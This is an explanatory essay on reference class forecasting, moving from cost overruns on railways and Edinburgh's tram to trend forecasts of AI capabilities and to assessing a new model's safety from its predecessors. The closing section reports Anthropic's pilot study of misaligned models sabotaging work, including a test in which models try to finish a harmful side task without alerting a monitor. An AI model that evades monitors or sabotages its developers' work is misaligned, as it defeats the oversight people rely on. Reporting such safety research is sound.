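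The correction assumes that the editor has not already toned down his estimate. To check, Kahneman and Tversky would ask him what share of manuscripts impress him more than this one and what share of books sell more than 12,000 copies. If both answers are 5%, he has matched his prediction to his enthusiasm. If he says 5% of manuscripts and 15% of books, he has already allowed for some uncertainty, and the full correction would adjust for the class average twice.

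An editor who follows this procedure will almost never predict a record-breaking bestseller. Kahneman and Tversky accept this because a fallible forecaster who tries to identify the rare exceptions will also pick many ordinary books. The range around the estimate should also stay wide. Under standard assumptions, it is √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the range for the whole class, so even with a correlation ρ of 0.6 it shrinks by only a fifth. People generally give much narrower ranges. In the experiments Kahneman and Tversky cite, the true value typically fell outside people's 98% ranges more than a quarter of the time.

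### From past overruns to a budget

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large projects, turned the outside view into a budgeting method called *reference class forecasting*, which the UK Department for Transport adopted in 2004. The method forecasts a project's inflation-adjusted cost overrun as a percentage of the estimate at approval. Kahneman and Tversky had suggested forecasting a percentage instead of an amount of money. The costs of two projects may be hard to compare, but their estimates may have been wrong by similar percentages.

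The planner with forty railways would use the method as follows:

1. Calculate how far each railway's final cost was above or below its estimate, in percent.
2. Sort the forty figures from lowest to highest.
3. Decide what risk of going over budget is acceptable. If it is 20%, find the figure that 80% of the railways did not exceed, which is the thirty-second in the list.
4. Add that percentage, called the *uplift*, to the estimate for the new railway.

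Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, gives the results for British use:

| Type of project | Average overrun | Uplift for a 50% risk | Uplift for a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 20% | 15% | 32% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34% | 23% | 55% |
| Rail | 45% | 40% | 57% |

The figures for roads come from 172 completed projects. In an example from the Department for Transport, planners who estimate a motorway at £100 million and accept a 20% risk of a cost overrun should budget £132 million.

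Flyvbjerg recommends the smaller uplifts for funders with many projects, because savings on one can pay for overruns on another. This seems slightly wrong. Such a funder should budget for the average overrun, which for all three project types is higher than the uplift that leaves a 50% chance of overrun, probably because a few projects go far over budget. If a ministry adds 15% to the budget of each of a hundred road schemes and the average overrun is 20%, it will probably run out of money.

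The method drops the last three of Kahneman and Tversky's steps. Every railway gets the same uplift, however confident its engineers are, as if nobody could predict which railways will overrun most. The details of the project still affect the forecast, because the uplift is a percentage of the engineers' estimate. Flyvbjerg would allow a lower uplift only if managers had evidence that they estimate costs better than the people who estimated the projects in the reference class. He later told a public inquiry that he had never seen such an adjustment turn out to be justified.

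Flyvbjerg blames overruns on optimism and on promoters who deliberately underestimate costs to win approval. He rejects poor data as an explanation because the resulting errors would average out to about zero. But even if every estimate were honest and unbiased, the errors in approved projects would not average out, because governments would be more likely to approve the projects with the lowest estimates for their type, and many of those estimates would be too low by chance. The uplift also corrects for this, because the reference class contains only projects that went ahead. Promoters who benefit from a low figure have no reason to apply an uplift, so someone independent has to do it.

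### The Edinburgh tram

These uplifts were first used in October 2004, when the engineering firm Arup reviewed the business case for Line 2 of Edinburgh's tram for a committee of the Scottish Parliament. The promoter had estimated a basic cost of £255 million and added £64 million for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Arup instead applied the rail uplifts to the basic cost. The reference class was 46 earlier rail projects, according to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013). Arup warned that its corrected figures were probably too low, because the uplifts were for projects ready for approval and Line 2 was at a much earlier stage.

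Accounts of the method sometimes compare Arup's figures with the final cost of Edinburgh's tram. But the route changed in the meantime, so the figures below are for different lines.

| Date | Line | Figure | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Line 2 | Promoter's estimate | £320m |
| 2004 | Line 2 | Corrected, 50% risk of overrun | £357m |
| 2004 | Line 2 | Corrected, 20% risk of overrun | £400m |
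| 2007 | Airport to Newhaven | Estimate in the business case | £498m |
| 2014 | Airport to York Place only | Final cost | £836m |

The tram opened almost three years late and stopped well short of Newhaven. The city council put the cost at £776.7 million. The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Chapter 25* raised this to £835.7 million by adding items the council had left out, including compensation to businesses and the cost of extra borrowing. It calculated that the whole line to Newhaven would cost more than £1 billion.

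A fairer test is to apply the 2004 uplifts to the 2007 estimate, which was about £449 million without its allowance for risk. The uplift for a 20% risk of overrun raises it to £705 million, and the 68% uplift for a 10% risk raises it to £754 million. Both figures are below the cost of the shortened line, but the comparison is rough because the uplifts exclude inflation and the final cost includes it.

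One overrun like this does not show that the uplifts were wrong. If a budget has an 80% chance of being enough, one project in five will exceed it, and the percentage does not show by how much. The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Chapter 21* suggests that the councillors who approved the tram may not have understood this.

There were also reasons to think this project was riskier than most. The council had set up a company called tie to manage it, and tie had never delivered a major project. The company planned to finish the design and move underground pipes and cables before the main construction. The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry considered this plan sensible and blamed the project's failure on tie not carrying it out. When tie signed the main contract, the design was unfinished and many of the pipes and cables were still in place. On 700 metres of one street, 302 remained after the contractor had supposedly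 finished moving them.

The outside view also had little influence on the 2007 budget. Staff at tie estimated the probability and cost of each risk they could think of and combined them in a computer simulation. This gave an allowance of just under £49 million, which they believed had a 90% chance of being enough. The allowance was about 11% of the rest of the estimate, but half the rail projects in Arup's reference class had overrun by 40% or more.

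A separate provision covered optimism, but tie reduced it when the staff responsible for each risk judged that they had dealt with that risk. The provision was supposed to correct that kind of judgement. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) warns that adjustments without objective evidence can bring the bias back. The estimate for moving pipes and cables included £11.5 million for risk, and that work went about £50 million over budget.

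### Evidence that the outside view helps

Kahneman and Tversky said when they proposed their procedure that nobody had systematically evaluated it. The evidence since then is favourable, but there is less of it than the method's popularity suggests. In one experiment that Flyvbjerg describes, new college students expected on average to do better than 84% of their peers. Students who first answered questions about their own and their peers' entrance scores gave ratings that were 20% lower, which was more realistic but still too high.

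In the most direct comparison of forecasting methods for projects, Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke tested reference class forecasting on data from real projects in 2016. It predicted both cost and duration better than the usual alternatives, which included simulations.

British officials have also revised the uplifts. The Department for Transport's *Optimism bias study* (2017) recommended changes for rail. Oxford Global Projects' *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* revised them more broadly, and De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021) assessed that revision for the department in *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research*. Better data on past overruns should improve the uplifts, but testing them requires comparing budgets that include them with actual costs.

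The largest experiments were about world politics. From 2011 to 2015, the Good Judgment Project recruited thousands of volunteers for forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. It randomly assigned some of them to a training course that lasted less than an hour and included advice to look for comparison classes, another name for reference classes. Welton Chang, Philip Tetlock and others reported in 2016 that trained forecasters had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than untrained ones in each of the four years. An improvement of that size would lower a score of 0.20 to between 0.178 and 0.188.

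This is a good result for an hour's work, but comparison classes were only one part of the course. Among other things, it also taught people to average several estimates and to learn from their mistakes. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from each part.

### How much the class matters

When Edinburgh later planned the extension to Newhaven, Oxford Global Projects made a forecast from light rail projects alone. Its uplifts were 17% for a 50% risk of overrun and 57% for a 20% risk. Arup's 2004 uplifts, from a class that included other kinds of railway, were 40% and 57%. For a project with a basic cost of £200 million, the budgets based on these two classes would differ by £46 million at a 50% risk and would be the same at a 20% risk.

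A recent study of US transit projects tested this more systematically. The researcher had a computer program group the projects by track length, number of stations, share of track underground and type of train, rather than by official categories such as light rail and metro. The program did not use costs or delays to form the groups. *Reference Class Forecasting Depends on How You Define "Similar"* (2026), the researcher's summary, reports that the uplifts changed with the grouping but does not give the size of the change. It also recommends reporting the results under several classes.

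The best class is the one that predicts best, as with Cheng's rival classes in court. Neither example shows which class that is. To find out, researchers would need to test the classes on projects they had left out when calculating the uplifts.

### The dispute over "the outside view"

People who forecast new technologies, wars and pandemics often appeal to the outside view too, and bloggers have argued for years about whether they should. The economist Robin Hanson, one of the main defenders of the outside view, argues that people too easily find reasons to think their own case is special, and that experiments on planning show how unreliable those reasons are. He has used the outside view even where there are few precedents, as when he treated the arrival of advanced machine intelligence as the next in a short series of jumps in economic growth, after farming and industry.

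The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2010 that people had come to use the phrase "outside view" to end conversations. Somebody had argued on the forum LessWrong that predictions of superhuman AI belong in the same class as prophecies of a new world, and that such prophecies have always failed. Yudkowsky complained that someone arguing this way can pick a class, announce its base rate and dismiss every detailed argument as an inside view. An opponent can do the same with another class, and neither has a reason to listen to the other. He accepted the outside view when a new case resembles earlier cases about as closely as they resemble each other.

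That condition seems right, and it leaves little to argue about with railways, because a new line through a city differs from earlier lines in much the same ways as they differed from each other. Yudkowsky's complaint is fair for events without close precedents, but it doesn't make detailed arguments any more reliable, and the curriculum team forecast badly despite having plenty of details.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, proposed in 2021 that people stop using the term "outside view". He listed many methods that people called by that name, including extending a trend, deferring to experts and distrusting any claim that sounds strange. He argued that the experiments on forecasting gave good evidence for using reference classes, and that people were citing that evidence to justify methods nobody had tested in the same way. If forecasters say "I extended the trend" or "I averaged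 three experts", others can ask how well that method works.

David Manheim, an experienced forecaster, keeps the term "outside view" but rejects the idea that each question has only one. In *Multitudinous outside views* (2020), he asks how long the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un will live. One could compare Kim with other North Korean men of 37, with his own family, or with dictators of small countries. Manheim argues that each class depends on a theory of what matters. A demographer and a political scientist will choose different classes for good reasons, so he recommends consulting several.

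Readers asked Manheim how to combine several reference classes. One pointed out that a plain average gives too much weight to classes that are irrelevant or nearly identical to each other. Manheim replied that an average is better than a single model, but that it's better still to work out what each model shows. For example, he had forecast share prices using the range implied by options, which are contracts whose prices depend on how much traders expect a share to move. He says this easily beat forecasters who had built their own models from past prices. Consulting several classes is still good advice, but forecasters also need to understand the case.

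### When the method works

Reference class forecasting needs enough completed cases to estimate the risk. Of 46 railways, only about nine had overruns above the uplift for a 20% risk. If these railways were a random sample of similar projects, the true risk could easily be anywhere from 10% to 33%. With 172 roads, the range is about 14% to 26%. A forecast is also less useful when the outcomes vary widely. In a forecast for a Swiss nuclear waste store, the recommended budget was about 14 billion francs for a 50% risk of overrun and 25 billion for a 20% risk. This usefully shows that the cost is very uncertain, but doesn't narrow it down much.

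The method also works only if the process that produced the earlier outcomes continues. Flyvbjerg found no improvement in the accuracy of cost estimates for transport projects over 70 years, so old projects are still a good guide to new ones. But using the method could change this pattern. If engineers start to include a margin for optimism in their estimates, adding the old uplift will correct for optimism twice. Contractors may also spend a larger budget just because it's available, so Flyvbjerg recommends strict contracts and incentives to control costs.

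Forecasters have to choose the reference class before looking at its rate, as in any other use of a record. A funding ministry can ensure this by publishing the classes and uplifts before anyone submits a project.

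## Forecasting what a new AI model will be able to do

A planner can forecast a new railway's cost overrun from those of forty old ones because cost estimates have not become more accurate over the decades. The average ability of past AI models would be too low a forecast for the next one, since companies build each model to do more than the last. Forecasters instead plot past models' abilities by release date, draw a line through the points and extend it to the next model. This is still an outside view, but it assumes that the rate of improvement will continue rather than that past results will repeat.

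The line needs a measure that works for models of very different ability. Most single tests don't, because models often go from failing nearly every question to answering nearly all of them correctly within a few years. Forecasters mostly use two measures that cover a wider range of ability.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the first in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks and averages their successful times to get each task's length. It then runs an AI model several times on every task and fits a curve:

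probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task and β is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model has a 50% chance of completing a task of length *h*, which is called its *50% time horizon*. If *h* is 12 hours and β is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on 3-hour tasks. If β is 0.5, tasks must be as short as 45 minutes for it to succeed that often.

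The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long a model can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. The people METR timed had no background in the project, so a two-hour task would take a new hire two hours.

### Epoch's Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch estimates each AI model's ability and each test's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the known results. Exam boards use similar statistical methods to compare pupils who sat different papers. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

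Epoch estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives a rule of thumb of five points per doubling of the 80% time horizon. Together these figures imply that the horizon doubles about every 130 days.

As Lewis (2026) complains in *General capability*, neither scale has a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement. Fithian (2026) found an example of this in METR's data, reported in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are not much harder for AI models than tasks that take 2 minutes, but difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

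### Forecasting Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. METR (2026) put its time horizon at 320 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 73 days later. If horizons double every *D* days, the forecast for the new model is:

320 minutes × 2^(73/*D*)

METR had calculated three doubling times, depending on how far back the record went:

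| Models included | Doubling time | Forecast for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 6 h 54 min |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 h 51 min |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 9 h 25 min |

The starting year determines the reference class. The record since 2019 includes more models and is less sensitive to one unusual year, but some of those models could barely write a coherent paragraph. The record since 2024 contains only models built by recent methods, but covers less than two years. The choice makes a difference of two and a half hours here, and far more in longer forecasts. For a year after Opus 4.5, the first row gives a horizon of 19 hours and the last gives 92.

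METR's result for Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes, above all three forecasts and closest to the last. The comparison is imperfect because METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March 2026, lowering the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The Opus 4.6 result includes this correction, but the forecasts started from an uncorrected figure of 320 minutes. Reducing that figure by the full 20% would put the forecasts at 5.5 to 7.5 hours, even further below the result.

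On METR's private tasks alone, however, Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 719 minutes to 431 (7 hours 11 minutes), which is between the first two forecasts (METR, 2026). About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and Opus 4.6 did remarkably well on a few of them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the gap only shows how much a handful of tasks can matter. If so, those few tasks also determine which of the three lines forecast best. The uncertainty was large from the start. METR's 95% range for Opus 4.5 was 170 to 729 minutes, which includes the new model's score.

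Doubling times are more stable than the horizons. If METR had overestimated the length of every task by half, every horizon would be too long by half, but the doubling time would be the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

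Changing the tasks has a larger effect. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The record of earlier models therefore depends on the current test, whereas a railway's final cost doesn't change when the ministry adds another railway to the list.

Fithian's finding is another reason to distrust the fastest trend line. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, had a horizon of about 6 minutes, so models since then have covered most of the range of horizons where progress is easy. The doubling time was about 113 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and Opus 4.5 nine months later. That comparison uses only two models, but both are above the easy range.

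### The jump to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, 61 days after Opus 4.6. Anthropic tracks its models on its own version of the ECI, which includes internal tests, so the scores are not comparable with Epoch's. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post, reads the scores off Anthropic's graph as about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview. That gain of about 8 points is three times the 2.6 points that Anthropic's earlier trend of 15.7 points a year would have added in that time.

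METR's measure can't show how far above the trend Mythos Preview was. Starting from Opus 4.6, the 196-day doubling time gives Mythos Preview a horizon of 15 hours, and the 89-day doubling time gives 19 hours. METR reported at least 16 hours for an early version, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. Its result would be consistent with either an ordinary model on the 89-day trend or an enormous jump.

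The 80% horizon is still well below the ceiling. It was a little over an hour for Opus 4.6, and Naam gives 4 hours for Mythos Preview, while even the 89-day line implies less than 2 hours. This agrees with the jump in Anthropic's index, since by Naam's rule 8 points should be about 1.6 doublings, or a threefold increase. But the confirmation is weak, because METR says reasonable changes to the curve can double a recent model's 80% horizon.

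Anthropic also published two estimates of how much its progress had sped up. The rate rose by a factor of 1.86 if the faster period starts with Opus 4.5, and by a factor of 4.28 if it starts with Opus 4.6. Putting the break just before the jump means choosing a reference class after seeing its rate, and it leaves very little in the second period except the jump.

Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which fit the earlier trend. Leaked information suggested that Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of larger models. A forecaster who used only Opus models as the reference class would have been about right for Opus 4.7 but wrong for the most capable Claude model.

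Ramez Naam, a technology writer, disputed the size of the jump. He used an AI model to convert Anthropic's score to Epoch's public scale and got a less impressive result. The blog post did not verify his conversion and noted that at least one older model's score looked wrong. Even if Naam was right, Mythos Preview was well above the earlier models on Anthropic's own scale.

### One step or a steeper line

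By November 2026 there was more evidence about whether Mythos Preview was an exception. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and seen results from unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes their estimate that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). The researchers attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI models helping with the research.

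The choice of which models to count made a difference again. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single step at Mythos Preview with the same slope on both sides, but he thinks the internal models rule that out. A forum post, *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), replots the same index and finds that it also fits a combination of a step and a steeper slope, with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. The difference between a step and a steeper slope matters a lot for a forecast a year ahead, because a step raises the line only once, while a steeper slope keeps adding to it.

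Outsiders can't do much to settle the question. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Naam argues that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, was not the cause. Both findings could be true if the money was spent on experiments and staff.

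OpenAI also keeps its own version of the index. It has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is about 17% faster than Epoch's 14 points a year. The two companies' indexes may not be comparable, but OpenAI's rate shows no sign of having doubled. Forecasters should be more hesitant to apply Anthropic's new slope to another company's next model than to Anthropic's own.

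### Why a trend continues, and what breaks it

The trend across past models helps predict what the next one will be able to do because the causes of progress have mostly grown steadily. Companies have increased training compute by a similar factor each year, collected more data and found many small improvements in method. When dozens of changes contribute to each model, no single change usually matters much, and the next model resembles the last one with a few more months of the same work added.

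A new training method can change how fast horizons grow. From late 2024, companies used far more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This may be why horizons have grown faster since 2024. But knowing about a new method is not enough to forecast a break in the trend. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls thinking that a large increase in reinforcement learning might produce a horizon of 8 hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, or about 3.5 hours on METR's later set of tasks. Progress was somewhat faster than before, but the very large jump did not happen.

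Companies can also increase scale suddenly, as Anthropic may have done with Mythos Preview. Anthropic said only that it could confidently attribute the gains it had identified to human research, and kept the details private. An outside estimate put the model's compute roughly on the industry's long-term trend, though that much compute could still have been a jump for Anthropic. If a larger model caused the faster gains, progress should return to its earlier rate once scale stops jumping.

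The trend line can also fail because the test has reached the limit of what it can measure. METR's January set had 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and people had completed only five of them under timed conditions. The other lengths were estimates, and METR found that one estimate in five is wrong by more than a factor of four.

In November 2026, METR released a new set of longer, more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement. In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such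 work because no program can quickly check the answer, so there is little reason to assume that the trend in coding results also holds for tasks requiring judgement.

### From test tasks to real work

An accurate forecast of a model's time horizon can still mislead someone who wants to know what the model will do at work. Naam compared time horizons with records of how AI agents performed inside two companies. By his adjusted estimate, agents at OpenAI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes. At Google, the figure was about nine minutes. The horizons he derived from capability scores were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

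Some of this gap arises because the people in METR's comparison were new to each project, while a company's researchers know their own code and may be up to ten times faster. Real tasks are also vaguer, and often have no answer that a program can check.

Naam concludes that real ability is growing much more slowly than the forecasts imply. OpenAI's data support part of this conclusion. *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the task length they could manage at a given success rate at least roughly doubled in seven months. That fits METR's slow trend as well as its fast ones. OpenAI warns that its staff may also have changed which tasks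 they gave to agents.

The success rates in October ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A company that wants to forecast how useful the next model will be should record results on its own tasks and extrapolate the trend, even if the record is short.

### Rival classes for longer forecasts

Small errors in an estimated doubling time produce large errors in a forecast several years ahead. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated that Mythos had a horizon of 87 hours. If horizons then doubled every month, it calculated, AI models would be able to do tasks that take a person more than five years by the end of 2026. It did not consider such rapid growth likely, and the growth did not occur. In November, Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's index to estimate that the best available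 models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

For forecasts of decades rather than months, some people prefer a different reference class. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI belongs with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for decades, because they first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to change the economy, for similar reasons.

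This class mostly concerns a different outcome from the one METR's lines track, so it contradicts them less than it seems to. A model could have a time horizon of a month while most firms still lacked the procedures, legal permission or trust to use it. The precedent is weaker where adoption is quick. AI companies can use their own models as soon as they finish training them, and faster research at those companies would feed back into the next model.

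Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used a third class in a 2021 report on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly an AI that can do any mental work a person can. He asked how likely AGI would seem to someone who knew only that researchers had been trying to build it since 1956 without success. His classes included other ambitious but feasible research goals. From these he estimated a chance of about 1 in 300 for the first year of trying.

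He then used a version of the rule of succession. If that first chance is 1/*m*, the chance of success within *k* more years after *n* years of failure is:

*k* / (*m* − 1 + *n* + *k*)

If *m* = 300, then after 64 years of failure by 2020, the chance of AGI in the 16 years to 2036 is 16/379, or about 4%. Laplace's original rule has *m* = 2 and gives 20%, but it implies that the researchers of 1956 had a 50% chance of succeeding in their first year. Davidson's central estimate rose to 8% when he also counted researchers and computing power as measures of effort, because both were growing quickly.

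The 8% estimate was a reasonable starting point for someone with no other information. But by design it left out what AI systems could already do, so it is now mainly of historical interest. Anyone who combined it with evidence from the following five years would have to revise it substantially.

### How the forecasts have scored

In March 2025, METR estimated that the time horizon of AI models was doubling every seven months, which turned out to be too slow. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of 60 minutes, that rate gives 158 minutes for Opus 4.5 nine months later, about half of what METR measured. People who had expected progress to stall were even further off.

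The best-known forecast in the other direction is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over AI research in 2027 and progress becomes explosively fast. Comments on *tdko's Shortform* (2025) noted that the scenario predicted a score of 85% on a standard coding test by the end of August 2025, but the best score had risen from about 64% at publication to 75%, roughly half the predicted gain. When Kokotajlo and his colleagues graded their predictions for 2025, they found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace.

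The scenario's curve may have been more accurate than the early misses suggested. One commenter read it as showing an 80% horizon of 4 hours at the end of 2025 and thought GPT-5's 25 minutes was strong evidence against it. If Naam's figure is right, Mythos Preview reached 4 hours about three months late. But Naam also calculates that the original scenario now overestimates the length of tasks agents can handle in real research by a factor of more than 100, so the forecast's accuracy depends on whether it was about METR's tests or about real work.

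Kokotajlo moved his dates later after publication and has since moved them earlier again. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him saying in November that the explosion will "be happening in 2027 after all". Mowshowitz, who also expects rapid progress, puts the chance that AI will be able to automate all AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he asks why people who changed their forecasts after METR's report were so sensitive to the exact points on one graph. His question seems fair, given how much of the underlying evidence Anthropic withheld.

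In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, the same questions about future AI results. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced such results in July 2025. Over four questions about AI tests, the superforecasters had given an average probability of about 10% to what happened, and the experts about 25%.

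The superforecasters had earned their reputation largely on politics and economics, where a forecast of little change is usually right. The more relevant record for these questions was that of AI tests, where results had been improving rapidly. Still, the four questions provide only about as much evidence as one or two independent ones, because the same few years of unexpectedly fast progress decided them all.

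## Judging a new AI model's safety by its predecessors' record

Forecasters expect a new AI model to be more capable than the last one. People who argue that it is safe often make the more modest assumption that it will behave no worse. Engineers make the same assumption when they replace the software in a vehicle or a nuclear plant, and some have worked out how much confidence it justifies.

### Replacing a system with one thought to be no worse

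An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a prior probability for every possible failure rate, and assessors can rarely justify that much detail. They may be able to defend only one belief, such as being 90% sure that the system fails less than once in 10,000 uses. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, considers every prior that fits them, and uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

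Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and colleagues (2020) applied this method to replacements in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-be-Better One*. A simple version goes as follows. The record of an old system gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is within an acceptable limit. The assessor has studied the changes and is 80% confident that the new system is no worse. If both beliefs are true, the new system is also within the limit, and the chance that both are true is at least:

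0.95 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.75

There is a 5% chance that the old system is over the limit and a 20% chance that the new one is worse. In the worst case these never happen together, so the argument has a 25% chance of failing.

| Confidence that the old system is within the limit | Floor for the new system, if 80% sure it is no worse | Floor, if 95% sure it is no worse |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 85% |
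| 95% | 75% | 90% |
| 99% | 79% | 94% |
| almost 100% | 80% | 95% |

The floor in the middle column never rises above 80%, however long the old system runs without trouble. An assessor who wants a higher floor has to study the changes more closely or test the new system. The true probability may be higher than the floor, because a system slightly worse than an excellent predecessor can still be within the limit.

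A longer record can even make it more likely that the new system is worse than the old one. Suppose two companies independently build systems, each with an even chance of being good or bad. The second is worse than the first only if the first is good and the second is bad, which has a 25% chance, so an assessor can be 75% sure that the second is no worse. If years of use then show that the first is good, that confidence drops to 50%, because the second must now also be good to be no worse. The 80% in the calculation must therefore be the assessor's confidence, after seeing the old record, that the new system is no worse.

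Littlewood and colleagues also warn that using the old system's likely failure rates as the prior for the new one can be too optimistic, even if the new system is certain to be at least as good. Suppose the old software had a 50% chance of being perfect and a 50% chance of a fault that spoils 1 task in 100. The new version completes 1,000 tasks without a failure. A fault as bad as the old one would almost certainly have shown up by then, so using the old rates puts the chance of failure on the next task at about 1 in 2.3 million. But if the developers only reduced the fault, so that it now spoils 1 task in 1,000, testing is less likely to reveal it. Such a fault has a 37% chance of causing no failures in 1,000 tasks, and the chance of failure on the next one is about 1 in 3,700.

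Tests of the new system can still raise the floor. Suppose the 75% applies to a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000, but the assessor only needs the rate to be at most 1 in 1,000. The least favourable prior then puts a 75% chance on a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 and a 25% chance on a rate just over 1 in 1,000. A run of 3,000 tasks without a failure has a 74% chance in the first case and a 5% chance in the second, so after such a run:

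(0.75 × 0.74) / (0.75 × 0.74 + 0.25 × 0.05) ≈ 98%

For the stricter limit of 1 in 10,000, the guaranteed floor would stay at 75% after any number of tests, because the true rate might be only slightly above the limit.

Conditions of use can change along with the system. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement & Statistical Evidence* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) extends the approach to such cases, with examples from vehicles and nuclear plants. If the assessor in the first example is only 90% sure that the new conditions are no harder than the old ones, the floor drops from 75% to 65%. AI companies often let a new model do more without supervision than the previous one, so this extra assumption is hard to avoid.

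### Anthropic's pilot report

Anthropic has published several reports on the risk that its models will cause a catastrophe without anyone telling them to. The main worry is a *misaligned* model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Such a model might sabotage safety research or hide weaknesses in the company's code. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) concluded that this risk was very low but not negligible.

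Anthropic inferred that Opus 4 was unlikely to be deceiving its testers partly from the record of Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier, widely used model trained in a similar way. Researchers inside and outside the company had spent at least several person-years looking for signs of dangerous aims in Sonnet 3.7 and had found no viable attempt at sabotage. The model had behaved in use much as it had in testing, and it had been poor at subtle deception when testers tried to draw it out.

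In one of the company's own tests, Opus 4 was more dangerous than its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, by one measure and less dangerous by another, which shows how hard it is to say whether a successor is "no worse". Each model had to complete a harmful side task without raising the suspicion of a second model acting as a monitor. When the monitor could not see the model's private reasoning, Sonnet 3.7 succeeded 16% of the time and Opus 4 succeeded 26%. When the monitor could see it, Sonnet 3.7 succeeded 11% of the time and Opus 4 never did, because it kept mentioning the side task after being told not to.

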